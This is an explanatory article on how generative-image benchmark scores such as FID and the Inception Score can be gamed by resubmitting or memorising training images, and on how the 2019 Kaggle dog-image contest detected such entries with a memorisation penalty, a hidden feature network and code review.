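# How generative-image leaderboards are gamed by memorising the training set, and how each strategy is caught

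## What a generative-image leaderboard scores

A generative image model is a program that learns to produce pictures from a collection of real ones, called the training set. The training images are a sample from an unknown probability distribution (photographs of dogs, say), and the model should produce new samples from the same distribution. For example, a model trained on 20,000 photographs of dogs should output dogs that appear in none of them.

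A generative-image leaderboard ranks models by a score. Each entrant submits a set of generated images, often tens of thousands, and the organiser's software scores the set, usually by how closely it resembles real images. The usual scores contain no term for novelty, so an entrant can climb the table by submitting the training set in some form. Producing copies or near-copies of particular training images is called memorisation. The one large case in which anyone has read the entrants' code is a 2019 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. In *On Training Sample Memorization*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) labelled the contest's top 1,000 submissions by hand and sorted memorisation into two kinds. It is intentional when the entrant designed for it, and unintentional when a model trained in the ordinary way still produces images close to its training images.

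### The models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the seed, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator is trained to tell the two apart, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. In the standard design, the generator never receives a real image as input, so it learns about the training set only through the discriminator. After training, the generator can turn new seeds into new images without the discriminator.

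An autoencoder also has two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training makes the output match the input as closely as possible. A plain autoencoder is not a generative model in the sense above, because it needs an input image to produce an output. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the encoder so that its lists follow a simple known distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. A user can then draw a random list from that distribution, feed it to the decoder as a seed and get an image that corresponds to no particular input.

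Many of the best current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives real images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added and learns to recover the clean images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, as many as 250 in some configurations.

### Why benchmarks score samples

Testers usually check whether a model generalises by trying it on held-out images, which are real images from the same source as the training set but not used in training. For a generative model, the natural measure is likelihood. Some models define a probability density $p(x)$, which measures how probable the model makes images at and around an image $x$. The tester averages $\log p(x)$ over the held-out images, and a higher average is better.

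A model that only copies its training images scores poorly on held-out likelihood. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. Its pictures look convincing because they are photographs, but the table gives almost no probability to photographs it does not contain.

A GAN has no usable density. Its generator is a fixed function, so one seed always gives the same image. If the seed has 100 numbers and a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288, the images the generator can produce form a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that the density at any point is then either infinite or zero. A held-out photograph will almost certainly lie off the sheet, where the density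 is zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity however good the generator is. A VAE's training objective at least gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though it can be hard to know how far the bound lies below the true value.

A GAN's likelihood can be estimated, but this takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues added a fixed amount of Gaussian noise around each GAN output, which gives every image some density. They then estimated the likelihood of small pictures of handwritten digits through a sequence of 10,000 intermediate distributions, repeated in 16 independent chains. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, object that the method needs extra assumptions and cite later work in which its estimates were sometimes poor.

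A model that mostly copies the training set can score well even when its likelihood is computed exactly. Theis and colleagues mix a good model $p$ with any other source of images $q$, in the proportions 1% and 99%. The mixture's density is at least $0.01\,p(x)$, so its log-likelihood is lower than the good model's by at most $\log 100$, about 4.61. On 32-by-32 images, the log-likelihoods of real models can differ by thousands. If $q$ is the lookup table, the mixture returns a training image 99% of the time but scores almost as well as $p$ on held-out images.

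Benchmarks score the generated images themselves. One way to do this is to have people judge them. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) hired online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and the results changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes. Borji (2021) writes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that human inspection is a weak test of variety, and that nobody can review enough images to use it throughout a model's development. A leaderboard that receives hundreds of entries a day therefore needs a formula to score them.

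### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the first formula to catch on. It relies on a feature network, a pretrained image classifier that turns each image into a list of numbers. Theirs was Inception, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The numbers here are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

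In this formula, $x$ is a generated image, $y$ is a class, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ for image $x$. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all generated images, and $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over those images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$, which is zero when $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)$ are identical and grows as they differ more. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

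The score is high when each picture clearly belongs to one class and the set as a whole covers many classes. If there were only four classes, a generated set spread evenly over them, with every picture certain to belong to its class, would have a divergence of $\log 4$ for each picture and a score of 4. A set in which every picture is certainly a beagle scores 1, the minimum, however good the pictures are.

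The Inception Score's formula does not use real images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) identified this drawback and proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance as a replacement.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The replacement is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It uses a feature network too, but takes the numbers from an earlier point: the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, which gives 2,048 features per image. Heusel and colleagues computed these features for all the training images and for 50,000 generated ones. They then reduced each collection to its mean and covariance and measured the distance between the two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

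$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. Each $\mu$ is a list of 2,048 feature averages, and $\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Each $\Sigma$ is a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries measure how each pair of features varies together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The cross term $(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}$ is a matrix square root, which gives $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$ when multiplied by itself. A lower FID is better, and the FID is zero when the means and covariances match.

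With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers and the sum fits on one line. Let the real images have mean 0 and variance 1 on that feature, and the generated images mean 0.3 and variance 0.8:

$$(0-0.3)^2 + \big(1+0.8-2\sqrt{1\times 0.8}\big) \approx 0.090+0.011 = 0.101$$

Most of this distance comes from the shift in the mean. The generated images also vary too little, which adds about a tenth of the total.

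The Kaggle paper by Bai and colleagues misprints the formula's cross term as $(\Sigma_r\Sigma_r)^{1/2}$, using the real covariance twice. In the example above, that gives $0.09+(1+0.8-2)=-0.11$, but a distance can't be negative. Their Inception Score formula also omits the exponential.

In its first tests, FID tracked image damage better than the Inception Score, which it replaced. Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of celebrity face photographs by increasing amounts, using noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved.

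Two sets of images can have the same feature mean and covariance but little else in common. In *What FID Hides* (2026), an optimiser adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their features matched the target statistics. The resulting images look like noise to a person, yet they get a better FID than 512 held-out real photographs.

FID is also biased when computed from a limited number of images, and small samples tend to make it too high. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, cite a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. Scores also vary with the random seed. For one family of models on ImageNet, *The FID Lottery* (2026) puts this variation alone at about 1.3% of the score, which is enough to reorder close entries.

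### The reference set

The real images used for comparison are called the reference set. This set may be the training set, include it along with other images, or exclude it. The choice is easy to overlook in a results table, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried about copying.

Benchmarks commonly use the training set as the reference set. Heusel and colleagues did so in 2017, and *Beyond Straightness* (2026) follows the standard ImageNet protocol, which compares 50,000 generated images with statistics from all of the roughly 1.28 million training images. The score therefore measures how well the generated images match the statistics of the training images, even though the model is supposed to produce new pictures. A benchmark can use held-out images as the reference set instead, which reduces how much a model gains by copying training images, though less than one might hope.

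The choice of reference set also affects the scores of honest entries. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared its output with six collections of real images. More steps generally gave better pictures. FID improved accordingly when measured against two collections of faces, but got worse against ImageNet and two other varied collections. An FID quoted without its reference set is therefore hard to interpret.

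### How far FID is still the standard in 2026

Papers on models trained on a fixed dataset such as ImageNet still report FID first. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) calls it the most widely reported metric while listing its flaws, and *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on radiology images, ranks it among the two most widely used.

Text-to-image systems, which generate images from written prompts, are now mostly evaluated without FID. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses FID for ImageNet but evaluates text-to-image generation with GenEval and DPG-Bench, which measure how well an image follows its prompt. *i1* (2026) evaluates a text-to-image model on five benchmarks that recent technical reports commonly use, and FID is not one of them. Public arenas also rank models by having people vote between pairs of images. Copying probably helps less in these settings, since a stored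 training image scores well only if it happens to fit the prompt.

Many recent generators get a better (lower) FID on ImageNet than real photographs do, although people can still easily tell their pictures from photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for the held-out validation photographs, measured against the training set. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) find pairs of models with nearly equal FIDs that differ clearly in realism and in how much of the variety in real images they cover. Some papers have begun to give FID less prominence. *FeaTok* (2026) gives its main results as a ratio averaged over six feature networks and puts ordinary FID in an appendix.

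A better score than real held-out photographs get does not prove copying. Yang and colleagues tuned already trained generators further to minimise FID directly. In this further tuning they used only the mean and covariance of the real features, with no real images, and one generator reached an FID of 0.72.

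## Why reproducing the training set earns a good score

### A GAN against plain copying

In a 2019 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gulrajani and colleagues tested whether copying the training set earns a good score. They trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They then scored the GAN's images and, as a competing entry, the training images themselves.

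| Score | GAN | Training images resubmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against the training set (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against the test set (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |

Copying wins on every row. The Inception Score rewards clear and varied pictures, and real photographs are both. In the second row, the entry and the reference set are the same collection, so the copy's FID is close to the minimum of zero. It probably misses zero only because the comparison used different samples from that collection. The third row matters most to organisers who hold back test images. Holding them back removes some of the gain, raising the copy's FID from 0.51 to 5.63, but the copy still beats the GAN by a wide margin even though the copier never had the test images.

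The GAN's 38.6 is a poor score by current standards. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports an FID of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 passes through the training data, though the pictures did not become correspondingly clearer. Better generators have narrowed the gap, but copying is still an easy way to get a good score. If the training set is the reference set, a complete copy has an FID of exactly zero, and no model can do better. If the reference set is held-out images, the copy scores as well as real photographs do. FID is the same whichever of the two sets counts as real. Yang and colleagues report an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation photographs against its training set, so the whole training set would also score 1.68 against the validation photographs, a strong result that requires no modelling.

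A score that rewards reproducing the training set can still help to compare models that people built for other reasons. Gulrajani and colleagues distinguish that use from a benchmark, where people develop models with the score in mind and may exploit any easy way to get a good result. Bai and colleagues say that both scores have this flaw and that their Kaggle contest had to address it.

### Why an unseen test set helps so little

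The training set and the test set are random samples from the same distribution. A large random sample has feature averages close to those of its distribution, so the two sets have similar averages. Resubmitting 50,000 training photographs therefore earns about the same FID as submitting 50,000 new photographs from that distribution.

The copier's only error is sampling error, which shrinks as the stored set grows. Suppose a copier stores $n$ real images chosen at random. Their feature means $\mu_n$ will differ from the true means $\mu$ by chance, and the expected squared difference, summed over all the features, is

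$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_n-\mu\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix. Ten times as many stored images cut this part of the error to a tenth. The error in the covariances shrinks with $n$ as well.

A generator's errors do not shrink in this way. If its pictures have slightly wrong textures, or it never produces some kinds of object, generating more pictures will not help. In the earlier one-feature example, the real images had variance 1 and the generated mean was off by 0.3, which added 0.09 to the FID. A copier's error in the mean adds the same amount, on average, with only about 11 stored images, since $1/11\approx 0.09$.

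Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, the smallest with 2,048 images. They measured FID against the training images and against 5,120 test images as the models went from generating new images to copying their training images. The two FIDs stayed nearly identical throughout.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from the generated images to the test set can differ from their distance to the training set by at most the distance between the training and test sets, which is small. For FID, the inequality applies to the square root of the score. An organiser who compares the two FIDs to detect copying may therefore see no gap when copying begins.

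### The sample-size argument

Gulrajani and colleagues also give a general argument, which covers any score that an organiser estimates from generated images. Suppose $m$ images are always enough to estimate the score to within some error $\varepsilon$, whatever the model. The argument compares a good model with a copier of that model:

1. Draw $m^2$ images from the good model and store them in a list. The copier returns images from this list at random, and can return the same one twice.
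2. Ask the copier for $m$ images. It is quite likely to return no image twice. With $m=100$, the list holds 10,000 images. The 100 images returned form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the same image. The expected number of repeats is about 0.5, and the chance of none is about 61%.
3. If there is no repeat, the 100 images are statistically the same as 100 fresh draws from the good model. Nobody could work out from them that a list exists.
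4. The estimate from those images has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the good model's true score and also within $\varepsilon$ of the copier's. The two true scores therefore differ by less than $2\varepsilon$.

In symbols, where $D(p,q)$ is the score of a model $q$ against the true distribution $p$:

$$\lvert D(p,q_{\text{good}})-D(p,q_{\text{list}})\rvert < 2\varepsilon$$

Suppose a model outputs random copies of its $N$ training images, and we compare it with the true distribution those images came from. If a score can be estimated from only about $\sqrt{N}$ images, copying will earn an almost perfect score. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 224.

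A score that needs few images cannot penalise copying, but needing many images does not guarantee that a score will. FID needs thousands of images for a stable estimate, yet it still ranked the copy higher. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore call the need for a large sample a necessary condition for penalising copying. They also concede that their premise, a guaranteed error bound for every model, is slightly too restrictive.

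They then measured how few training images a copier needs to store to outscore a GAN. They trained the GAN on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and expected it to be able to produce at least 100,000 or so visibly different pictures. They compared its score with that of $n$ stored training images, for many values of $n$. The copier beat the GAN with 32 images on the Inception Score and 1,024 on FID, so the GAN's much greater variety counted for little on either measure. A copier would need more images to beat a better generator.

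From this they derive a minimum standard for a useful model $q$: it should beat memorisation of the training set.

$$D(p,q) < D(p,\hat p_{\text{train}})$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ stands for a copier that returns training images at random. The organiser can't compute either side exactly, because the true distribution $p$ is unknown, but can estimate both with held-out images. In practice, this means scoring the training set as if it were an entry and listing the result on the leaderboard. The GAN in the table above fails this standard, with an FID of 38.6 against the training set's 5.63. The standard does not apply to tasks that copying would solve. Gulrajani and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recover the pose of 3D objects. Such a model need not match the true distribution any better than the training set does.

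### A critic network as the score

To make the standard achievable, Gulrajani and colleagues test a score that depends on a very large sample. For each entry, the organiser trains a new network, the critic, to tell real images from generated ones. The critic resembles a GAN's discriminator, but the organiser trains it after the generator is finished, so the generator cannot adapt to it.

The critic $f$ turns each image into one number. Training raises the average number for real images and lowers it for generated ones, while a penalty stops the output from changing too steeply between similar images. Leaving the penalty aside, the score is the largest gap that training can open up:

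$$D(p,q)=\sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]\Big)$$

The first average is over real images and the second is over generated ones. The symbol $\sup$ means the highest value over all functions $f$ the critic network can represent. A low score is good because it means the critic could not separate the entry's images from real ones.

This score penalises copying because the critic can overfit to a small, fixed set of images. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 256 generated images in each batch, or about 25 million in total. A generator that doesn't copy can produce new images at every step. One that reproduces 50,000 stored images has to repeat each about 500 times, so the critic can learn to recognise them individually and give each a low value.

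On CIFAR-10, with the test set as the reference, the GAN scored 12.9 and the copied training set scored 14.7, so the earlier order was reversed and the GAN beat copying. With the training set as the reference, the GAN scored 12.8 and the copy scored 0.00017, because no critic can distinguish a set of images from itself. The method therefore works only with held-out images.

A larger critic makes the score stricter. In the experiment with shrunken ImageNet photographs, a copier would have needed more than a million stored images to beat the GAN. With a critic that had a quarter as many channels in each layer, 32,768 were enough.

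A model can score worse than the copied training set without copying any of it, so such a result is no evidence that an entry copies. In a second comparison on CIFAR-10, the copied training set scored 14.62 and the best of 64 GANs scored 12.97. The best PixelCNN++, a model that generates an image pixel by pixel, scored 16.17 and the best VAE scored 18.11, both worse than copying. Gulrajani and colleagues suspect that the score favours GANs because their training objective closely resembles it.

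The main obstacle to using a critic on a leaderboard is the number of images it needs. Many contests accept a fixed upload of some tens of thousands, and a critic would overfit to an honest upload of that size just as it does to a copied one. The organiser therefore needs the generator itself and enough computing power to run it millions of times.

With few images, a trained classifier may detect very little. In Hao Chen's *What FID Hides*, a small network is trained to separate two sets of 200 images by their features. Chen altered one set in four ways, such as reducing its variety or leaving out whole classes, and did this for two datasets. With false alarms limited to 5%, the classifier test detected the change in 3% to 30% of trials, depending on the alteration and the dataset.

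A critic can also overfit to the limited set of held-out images. To check whether this changes the ranking, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against 10,000 held-out images and again against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. Software differences can also shift the scores, so every entry has to be scored with the same implementation. Within one implementation, 50 repeats on a single GAN had a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the mean. Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the critic as a testbed, not a standard benchmark.

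### What the FID formula leaves out

FID compares means and covariances computed over whole sets of images, so it does not measure whether any particular image duplicates a training image.

Chen proves in *What FID Hides* that for any distribution with some variation, a different distribution exists with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between the two is zero. For example, a single feature might follow a standard Gaussian in the real images, with mean 0 and variance 1, and be either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability in the generated images. The generated images then also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is zero, although none of them has a value near 0, where real images are most common.

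Chen optimised the 512 noise images mentioned earlier to match a sample of ImageNet photographs, and they got a better FID than the held-out real photographs, 24.7 against 58.6. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 against 76.0.

All four numbers are high partly because 512 images are far too few to estimate a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix. The optimiser also worked directly on the reference set that Chen then used for scoring. A contestant with only the training set would probably gain less against a hidden reference set. Copying training images requires no optimiser, because real photographs already have roughly the right means and covariances.

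In another experiment, which comes closer to copying, Chen took features from real images, replaced up to half of them with slightly altered duplicates of real ones, and then restored the original mean and covariance. FID responds to copies only if they change the mean or covariance, so its rank correlation with the share of duplicates stayed between −0.10 and 0.06, depending on how much Chen altered the duplicates.

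### When copying costs diversity

Copies pull the averages of a generated set towards those of the copied images. If the copied images are also the reference set, FID improves. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, tested this on medical scans without using a generator. They took 500 MRI slices from each of three collections (brain, knee and spine) and split each group into a training part and a test part. They then replaced 5%, 15%, 30% and 45% of the test slices with training slices and compared the result with the training part. FID improved (fell) as the share of duplicates rose, even though more duplicates in a hospital's data would mean that more patients' scans had leaked.

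This outcome is almost guaranteed, because the procedure gradually turns the test part into the training part. With so few slices, only the direction of the change is informative. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) describes the same kind of swap with two sets of 30,000 real images. FID changed almost linearly with the share of copied images, with an R-squared above 99.5%. Each additional batch of copies improved the score by about the same amount, so an entrant can benefit from copying only part of the reference set.

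Copying can also make FID worse if the copied set is small and the reference set is more varied. A diffusion model in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025), with about half a billion parameters and trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, may be an example. Favero and colleagues took memorisation to start when the model's error on held-out images stopped falling while its error on the training images kept falling. FID fell to 5.4 at about that point, then rose as training went on.

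Favero and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10, both training and test images, as their reference set. The 16,384 images the model learned from made up only about 27% of that set. The researchers attribute the rise in FID to a loss of variety relative to the full set.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Favero and colleagues counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Only about 1% met this rule by the end of training, so whole-image copying is unlikely to explain the rise by itself. Partial copying might contribute. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models overproduce common pieces of their training examples before they reproduce whole examples. This overproduction reduces variety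 without adding to the count of copies.

The rise may also have a cause unrelated to copying. In the run that Marion and Wu describe in detail, on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, FID against both the training and the test images fell, rose and then fell again during training. They attribute this to how the optimisation proceeds, but have not found the mechanism, and they did not see it in similar runs on ImageNet. The rise that Favero and colleagues observed could be a temporary one of this kind.

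The choice of reference set can reverse the result. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) also trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, but compared each model's output with its own training subset. When a model copied a large share of its training images, its FID was close to the best possible. Lack of variety doesn't worsen a copying model's score in this comparison, because the reference set is no more varied than the copies.

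The stored lists of training images tested by Gulrajani and colleagues are cleaner evidence that copying too few images hurts the score, because they involve no training that could confuse the result. The lists beat the researchers' GAN on FID only once they reached 1,024 images. A contest that hands out tens of thousands of training images gives entrants far more than that.

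## How the 2019 Kaggle dog-image contest was set up and what it found

In the summer of 2019 Kaggle gave entrants 20,579 photographs of dogs and asked each for 10,000 new pictures. One of the organisers, Colin Raffel, had co-written Gulrajani and colleagues' paper on benchmarks that reward copying. Bai and colleagues write that they predicted before the contest began that entrants would memorise the training set. They knew of no earlier large contest for generative models, and they wanted to learn how reliable the usual scores would remain when people competed on them.

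### Rules, dates and prizes

The photographs came from ImageNet and covered 120 breeds, with about 170 photographs of each. Each photograph had a breed label and a rectangle marking the dog's position, as the second-placed entrant, yabea, noted in *Generative Dog Images 2nd place solution (Japanese)* (2019).

Entrants submitted code that had to train a model and output 10,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels when run on Kaggle's servers. Kaggle then scored the images and returned a public score. In *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019), Kan and Culliton, two of the organisers, call this format novel. They had GANs in mind but accepted any kind of generative model.

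Kaggle ranked the entries by Memorization-Informed FID (MiFID). If an entry's images are too close, on average, to their nearest training images, MiFID multiplies the ordinary FID by a penalty that makes the score worse. Otherwise, MiFID equals the ordinary FID.

According to yabea, the contest ran from 28 June to 14 August, and Kaggle published the final ranking on 29 August. In the two weeks after the contest closed, the organisers reprocessed all the submissions and removed those that broke the rules. The top five teams won $2,000 each, and Bai and colleagues report that the top 100 received Kaggle medals.

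A team could submit as many programs as it liked, but before the deadline it had to choose two without knowing their private scores. Its final rank was based on the better of those two scores. If every submission had counted, a team could have sent in hundreds of slightly different versions and been ranked on whichever happened to score best.

### What the sandbox prevented

Kaggle ran the programs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with three restrictions.

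| Restriction | What it prevented | Why copying still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hours per submission on one P100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia | Buying a better rank with more hardware | Copying images takes very little computing |
| No internet access | Downloading more dog photographs, or a model that somebody had already trained | A copier needs only the photographs that Kaggle supplied |
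| No reloading of checkpoints (saved states of a partly trained model) | Stretching the nine hours by training over several sessions | A copier can finish in one session |

Kan and Culliton also intended the closed environment to keep out images that no model had generated. It stopped entrants from making pictures elsewhere and uploading them, but they could still submit a program that simply copied the training photographs, and some did. Bai and colleagues credit the closed environment with preventing many forms of intentional memorisation, but concede that FID could still be gamed.

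The restrictions controlled what could enter the sandbox from outside, but the training photographs had to be inside it because legitimate models needed them too. At 64 by 64 pixels, the collection takes up about 250 megabytes uncompressed, which a program can easily hold in memory. An entry of 10,000 distinct copies would use just under half of the photographs.

The time limit was a serious constraint only for honest entrants. yabea found StyleGAN, one of the strongest image generators of the time, too demanding for nine hours on one processor, so yabea started from a simple GAN and added parts of BigGAN, a larger design, one by one. The FID fell to about 37, then to about 27 when yabea replaced the network's ordinary layers with a deeper type of block. It reached about 15 once yabea also trained the discriminator to classify the breed. Training took 50,000 steps, close to the most that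 the time limit allowed. yabea warns that the same techniques worked for some entrants and not for others, and that the results would have been completely different with more computing power. Copiers gain a larger lead when honest models are weaker, so a compute limit that makes a contest fairer probably also makes copying more rewarding.

### The hidden network and the hidden dogs

Kaggle computed public leaderboard scores with Inception-v3, using the training set as the reference set. Both were available to everyone, so entrants could compute their public scores on their own machines, as yabea points out. This let them compare as many versions of a model as they had time for.

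The private leaderboard used a different feature network, NASNet, which is also an ImageNet classifier. The organisers chose it because it separated copied entries from honest ones well. They also used a different reference set, which mixed the ImageNet dogs with a private collection of dog pictures and others from the internet. Kaggle deliberately kept its descriptions of the network and the reference set vague during the contest. Each leaderboard used a single network to compute the features for both the FID and the memorisation penalty.

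The hidden network, NASNet, may not share Inception's quirks, so it guards against models that suit them. The wider reference set guards against models that match the 20,579 training dogs but not dogs in general.

Neither change does much against copying. A copied photograph of a dog is a real photograph, so it has realistic features whichever network computes them. The private reference set also still contained ImageNet dogs, so some copied images would have matched reference images exactly. Bai and colleagues name the three groups of dogs but don't give their sizes, so the share of exact matches is unclear. Even a reference set of entirely new dogs would have removed only some of the advantage of copying.

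### Entries and outcome

The contest drew 924 teams. The organisers' two papers give different submission counts. Kan and Culliton first reported over 37,000, or about 40 per team, in *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle*. Bai and colleagues later reported 11,192, or about 12 per team. Kan is an author of both papers, but neither explains the difference. The larger number may include programs that crashed or never received a score, though that is a guess.

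The smaller number fits the rest of the 2021 paper better. Its introduction describes a data release of over a hundred million generated images, and 11,192 submissions of 10,000 images each make about 112 million. However, the paper's list of released files includes only the 1,675 submissions that teams selected for final scoring, which contain about 17 million images. That count is close to the maximum of 1,848 that 924 teams could select.

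Bai and colleagues labelled the top 1,000 entries and found that at least 500 were legitimate, so at most half used intentional memorisation. The methods ranged from submitting the training photographs to designing a GAN that memorised them.

The memorising entries had the lowest FIDs on both leaderboards, even after the switch to NASNet and a wider set of dogs. Entries based on memorisation GANs reached the top tier, and the organisers banned them after a long debate. Almost all the entries the organisers removed were designed to memorise the training set. Without the memorisation penalty and the code review, many of the leading places would have gone to entries that copied the training set.

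Among the honest entries, BigGAN, StyleGAN and SAGAN (a GAN that can relate distant parts of an image) did best. Entrants generally began with simpler models and moved on to more complex ones, but one team reached the private top ten with DCGAN, a design from 2015, plus a technique that limits how sharply the network's output can change. Entrants reported that a larger model trained for fewer passes through the data produced more varied dog images than a smaller model trained for longer.

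### How far the hidden score reshuffled honest entries

Bai and colleagues compared the ranking by FID under Inception with the ranking under NASNet. Over all 1,675 final entries, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.93, where 1 means identical order. This sounds like close agreement, but in a long list it leaves room for large shifts. The correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

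where $n$ is the number of entries and $d_i$ is the number of places that entry $i$ moves between the two rankings. With $n=1675$ and $\rho=0.93$, the average of $d_i^2$ is about 32,700, and its square root is about 181 places. The average shift that Bai and colleagues report, ignoring direction, is 124.6 places.

Much of the agreement comes from easy comparisons. Any decent network can tell a convincing dog from a brown smear, and both networks put the copied photographs near the top. When Bai and colleagues looked only at 500 legitimate entries, changing the hidden half of the score moved them by an average of 94.7 places, or 18.9% of the list. If the ranks run from 1 to 500, as the percentage implies, that is more than half the average of about 167 places that a random shuffle would produce.

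The top of the ranking also changed with the network used to compute the score, and only one team placed in the top five under both networks. Each top-five place paid $2,000, so the organisers' choice of network determined who won most of the prize money.

Some of these shifts may have been deserved. Entrants could compute their public scores themselves, so a team could keep whichever version happened to score best under Inception. A team that did this had no claim to the same advantage under another network, and in such cases the two-entry limit and the hidden score worked as intended.

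Other shifts in rank were arbitrary. If two models don't copy, but one gets the fur wrong and the other the shape of the legs, two networks can rank them differently without either ranking being the correct one. The organisers had picked NASNet for its ability to expose copying, which does not make it better at ranking models that don't copy. An organiser could screen for copies with one network and rank the remaining entries with several others. Bai and colleagues also released 50,000 human ratings of quality and variety for images from the top 100 teams, which can be used to check which network agrees better with people.

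Bai and colleagues attribute the reshuffling to the change of feature network, but the reference set changed at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of it came from the network. They also set the 18.9% shift in rank beside the score improvements of less than 5% on which papers often base a claim to the best result. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a tiny difference in score can move an entry dozens of places in a crowded table. Bai and colleagues say people can barely see any difference in quality among the top 100 submissions. Samples from ranks 1 to 100 do get visibly worse further down, so the final ranking still carried some information about quality, though it was much less informative about neighbouring entries.

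### Fréchet hacking

Experiments from 2026 provide stronger evidence for hiding the scoring network. They tested optimising a score based on a known network directly, which is much more aggressive than choosing among finished models.

Yang and colleagues tuned generators directly to lower a Fréchet distance, then checked them with networks not used in the tuning. For each network, they divided the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by the distance of 50,000 real validation photographs from the same set. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the real photographs are, and a lower ratio is better. The table gives the ratios for one ImageNet generator before and after they tuned it to lower its distance under Inception.

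| Feature network | Before tuning | After tuning on Inception | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 76% |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 38% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 26% |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 | 16% |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 10% |

The generator improved under every network, but by far the most under the one it had trained on. Under Inception, its images ended up closer to the training set than real photographs are, but under CLIP they were still 21 times as far away as real photographs. Tuning on DINOv2 cut the ratio under DINOv2 from 10.13 to 2.11 but raised the ordinary FID from 3.31 to 4.89. Versions tuned on newer networks produced objects with better structure than the version with the lowest FID, despite having much higher FIDs.

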